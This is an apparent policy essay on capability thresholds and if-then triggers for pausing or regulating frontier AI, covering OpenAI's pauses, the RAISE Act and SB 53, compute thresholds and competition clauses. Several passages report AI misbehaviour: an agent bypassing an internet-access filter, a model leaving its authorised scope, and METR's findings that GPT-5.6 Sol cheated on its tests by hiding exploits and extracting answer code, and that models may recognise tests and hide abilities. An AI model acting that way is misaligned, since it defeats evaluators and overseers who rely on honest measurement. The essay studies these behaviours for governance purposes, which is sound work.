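OpenAI's larger pauses followed incidents. On 18 August, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, it announced the two-week pause in part of its training, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in training bypassed a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Press Trust of India's "OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs" (September 2026). It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

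That pause seems to have been short or narrow. The median OpenAI researcher used about $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October, 62 percent more than in September, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on OpenAI's data.

These pauses fit the Dutch distinction between early signals and convincing ones. OpenAI's tests had shown rising cyber abilities for months, but the company's largest pause came after an agent had misbehaved. A trigger based on incidents is persuasive and hard to dispute, but it requires something to go wrong first, and it is useful only if that first failure is small.

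*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on LessWrong, argues that a careful person in 2020 might have demanded a pause if AI showed deceptive or misaligned behaviour, or pretended to be aligned. The post says that models have now done or nearly done these things, and that companies should pause as if they had promised to. This is a reasonable complaint about thresholds that nobody wrote down. But a commitment from 2020 would have had to specify whether deception in a contrived test counts, and people have only learned since then why that matters.

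### Thresholds in law

Legal thresholds have so far determined which companies must test, publish and report. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's "New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models" (April 2026). Like California's SB 53, it applies its main duties to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Both laws require these companies to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, within 72 hours in New York. Neither law requires a company to stop when a model reaches a given capability.

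In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, six companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's "Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development" (September 2026). The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. It sets no threshold, though an auditor might later check whether a company has crossed one if someone sets it.

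The October bill that would let the US government suspend a model with a judge's consent is the closest thing to a legal trigger with a strong consequence. Because it applies only to imminent danger, T is almost equal to D in the formula, so the bill could work only if the response took a few days at most. Amodei's November proposal would take effect earlier, at a capability threshold, but he has not said where that threshold should be.

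A threshold in computing power also becomes outdated in two ways. Companies train with more computing power every year, so a threshold that once covered only the most advanced models comes to include ordinary ones. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the EU's threshold by the middle of 2025. Developers also become more efficient, and Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given performance falls about threefold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would take fewer than 4 × 10²⁴ in 2029, which is below the EU's threshold.

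The European Commission can change its threshold without new legislation, which is better than the fixed numbers that Dean Ball disliked in California's vetoed bill. In their first essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor similarly object that regulation tends to create categories and might freeze an industry's products and business models too early. That objection is weaker against a threshold that requires testing than against one that requires a licence.

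### Gaming and disputed readings

AI models can distort the measurements that trigger stricter rules. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated in the same setup. In one task the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal METR's tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR concluded that its measurement of task length depended heavily on how it detected and treated the cheating. Such cheating makes a model look more capable and can set off a false alarm. A model that recognises a test, as Astra did about half the time in another evaluation, could instead hide an ability, and the rules would then not tighten.

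The companies also control much of the evidence. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. When METR examined how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster, which is a fair reason. METR admitted that the public therefore has to trust its judgement more than it would like.

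People who measure AI progress honestly still get different results. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's published figures in the preceding weeks were 1.5 and 1.7, and in informal polls its staff guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR's figure was higher than Anthropic's published ones partly because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released, so a trigger that covers only released models would take effect late.

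Anthropic's policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that it appears to have been crossed already, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement). This is her reading, not a finding by Anthropic. It shows that a vague threshold leaves room for argument just when a decision is due.

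There is a similar dispute over tests of long tasks. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than in METR's tests, and that the gap is growing. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46 percent of its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. By that measure, the task length at which models succeed half the time is at most about four hours, not 40. A tenfold difference is 3.3 doublings, so the choice of measure moves a trigger's date by about a year. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so its figures are not a clean trend either.

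Results from METR's new tasks partly support Naam. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design evaluations, its staff judged none of what they produced useful. It also reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the move to more creative evaluations and was not surprised that the models fell short.

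A rule can specify in advance how to handle uncertainty. Suppose a rule took effect when research speed doubled. On Anthropic's benchmark index, METR's central estimate was 1.9, which would not trigger the rule, but the top of the 95 percent confidence interval was 2.8, which would. A rule that uses the top of the interval takes effect earlier, but is also triggered by mistake more often. Anthropic made a similar choice when it applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without proof that the model needed them.

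### Competition and escape clauses

Karnofsky suggested that early voluntary commitments could contain an escape clause letting a company stop keeping its promise if a competitor that had made no such promise was close to building more capable models. Anthropic's February 2026 version is looser because the company only has to lack a significant lead and no longer needs to point to an irresponsible rival.

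If a company pledges to pause only while it has a significant lead, the pause shrinks that lead as rivals keep working. A company that is six months ahead and counts three months as significant can pause for about three months. A company only two months ahead would not pause, nor would one that is behind. The pledge therefore restrains companies least in a close race, when they are most likely to neglect safety.

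A law removes this problem among the companies it covers. Between countries, some people propose a treaty that states would sign now but that would bind them only once someone found a dangerous capability. *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem*, on LessWrong, discusses such a treaty and the objection that it amounts to racing to the brink and hoping to stop there. States may find it easier to sign before the limits restrict them, but the leading country would have the most to lose when the limits took effect. Verification would also have to work by then, so inspectors would need access to data centres well before anyone reached the threshold.

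### Triggers in a fast takeoff

In the worked example, a trigger at 20 hours gives three doublings of warning. That is 12 months if task length doubles every four months, six months if it doubles every two, and three months if it doubles every month. A fast takeoff shortens the doubling time because AI speeds up its own development. A trigger designed for the trend before a takeoff therefore gives less warning in a fast takeoff, which is the case people want it for.

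The best remedy is to respond faster. A rule that a company must keep its newest model out of AI research can take effect on the day the threshold is crossed, if the law already exists and evaluators already work inside the company. A rule that starts with a public consultation takes longer. Lowering the threshold also helps, but the rules may then tighten earlier than necessary. A threshold of 2.5 hours would leave six doublings in task length, or 12 months even if task length doubled every two months. But models passed that point in 2025, and nothing disastrous had followed by the end of 2026.

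### Whether each side could accept such rules

Narayanan and Kapoor have accepted part of this approach by planning an early warning system for capability thresholds. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say that crossing such thresholds is necessary but not always sufficient for real-world effects, and that it would put their theses under much greater strain. They also stress that the system measures the present and does not predict. It would therefore give little warning unless governments set the thresholds well below the point of danger.

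They would have a good objection to a trigger based on capability alone. Their view allows AI methods to improve at any speed while society changes slowly, so such a trigger could fire in a normal world too. In the earlier table, triggers lead to a loss of 2 if AI is normal. If they also fire needlessly in half of all normal worlds, and each time add a loss of 10, the average loss rises to 7. Triggers are then better than resilience alone only if a takeoff is more than about 15 percent likely, instead of about 5 percent.

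A government can reduce that cost by basing the trigger on how much AI speeds up AI research rather than on task length. If outside bottlenecks hold, the speedup will stay small, whereas in a takeoff it will keep growing, so this trigger would better distinguish the two futures. OpenAI has proposed that companies track and publish signs that AI is speeding up its own development. METR's study of Anthropic shows that outsiders can already roughly estimate the speedup, though not yet precisely enough for a court.

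The consequence can also be chosen to suit Narayanan and Kapoor, since a trigger need not restrict anyone. When open-weight models reach a certain skill at hacking, a law could release money for hospitals and small agencies to fix their systems, without a new vote. This would be a timely resilience measure and would address their complaint that governments fail to invest. They would probably also accept a duty to test or report at a higher threshold. A power to block models would still be hard for them to accept because it acts on anticipated harm, but a legislature could at least pass it through the normal process with a fixed expiry date.

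People who expect a fast takeoff doubt these rules for different reasons. To Kokotajlo and Lifland, whose AI Futures Project wants a pause now, a trigger that depends on better evidence may look like permission to continue until it is too late. They could still accept triggers as a minimum, since a trigger that fires early is better for them than no rule, and they could keep arguing for a pause under such a law.

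The threshold would be the hardest point to agree on. In METR's pilot survey, the superforecasters' forecasts came close to the experts' only when they assumed that AI outperformed researchers on month-long projects. A month of work is about 160 hours, which is the danger point in the worked example. A 12-month response would have to start a year before AI reached that point, so sceptics would have to agree to the trigger a year before they saw the result that would persuade them.
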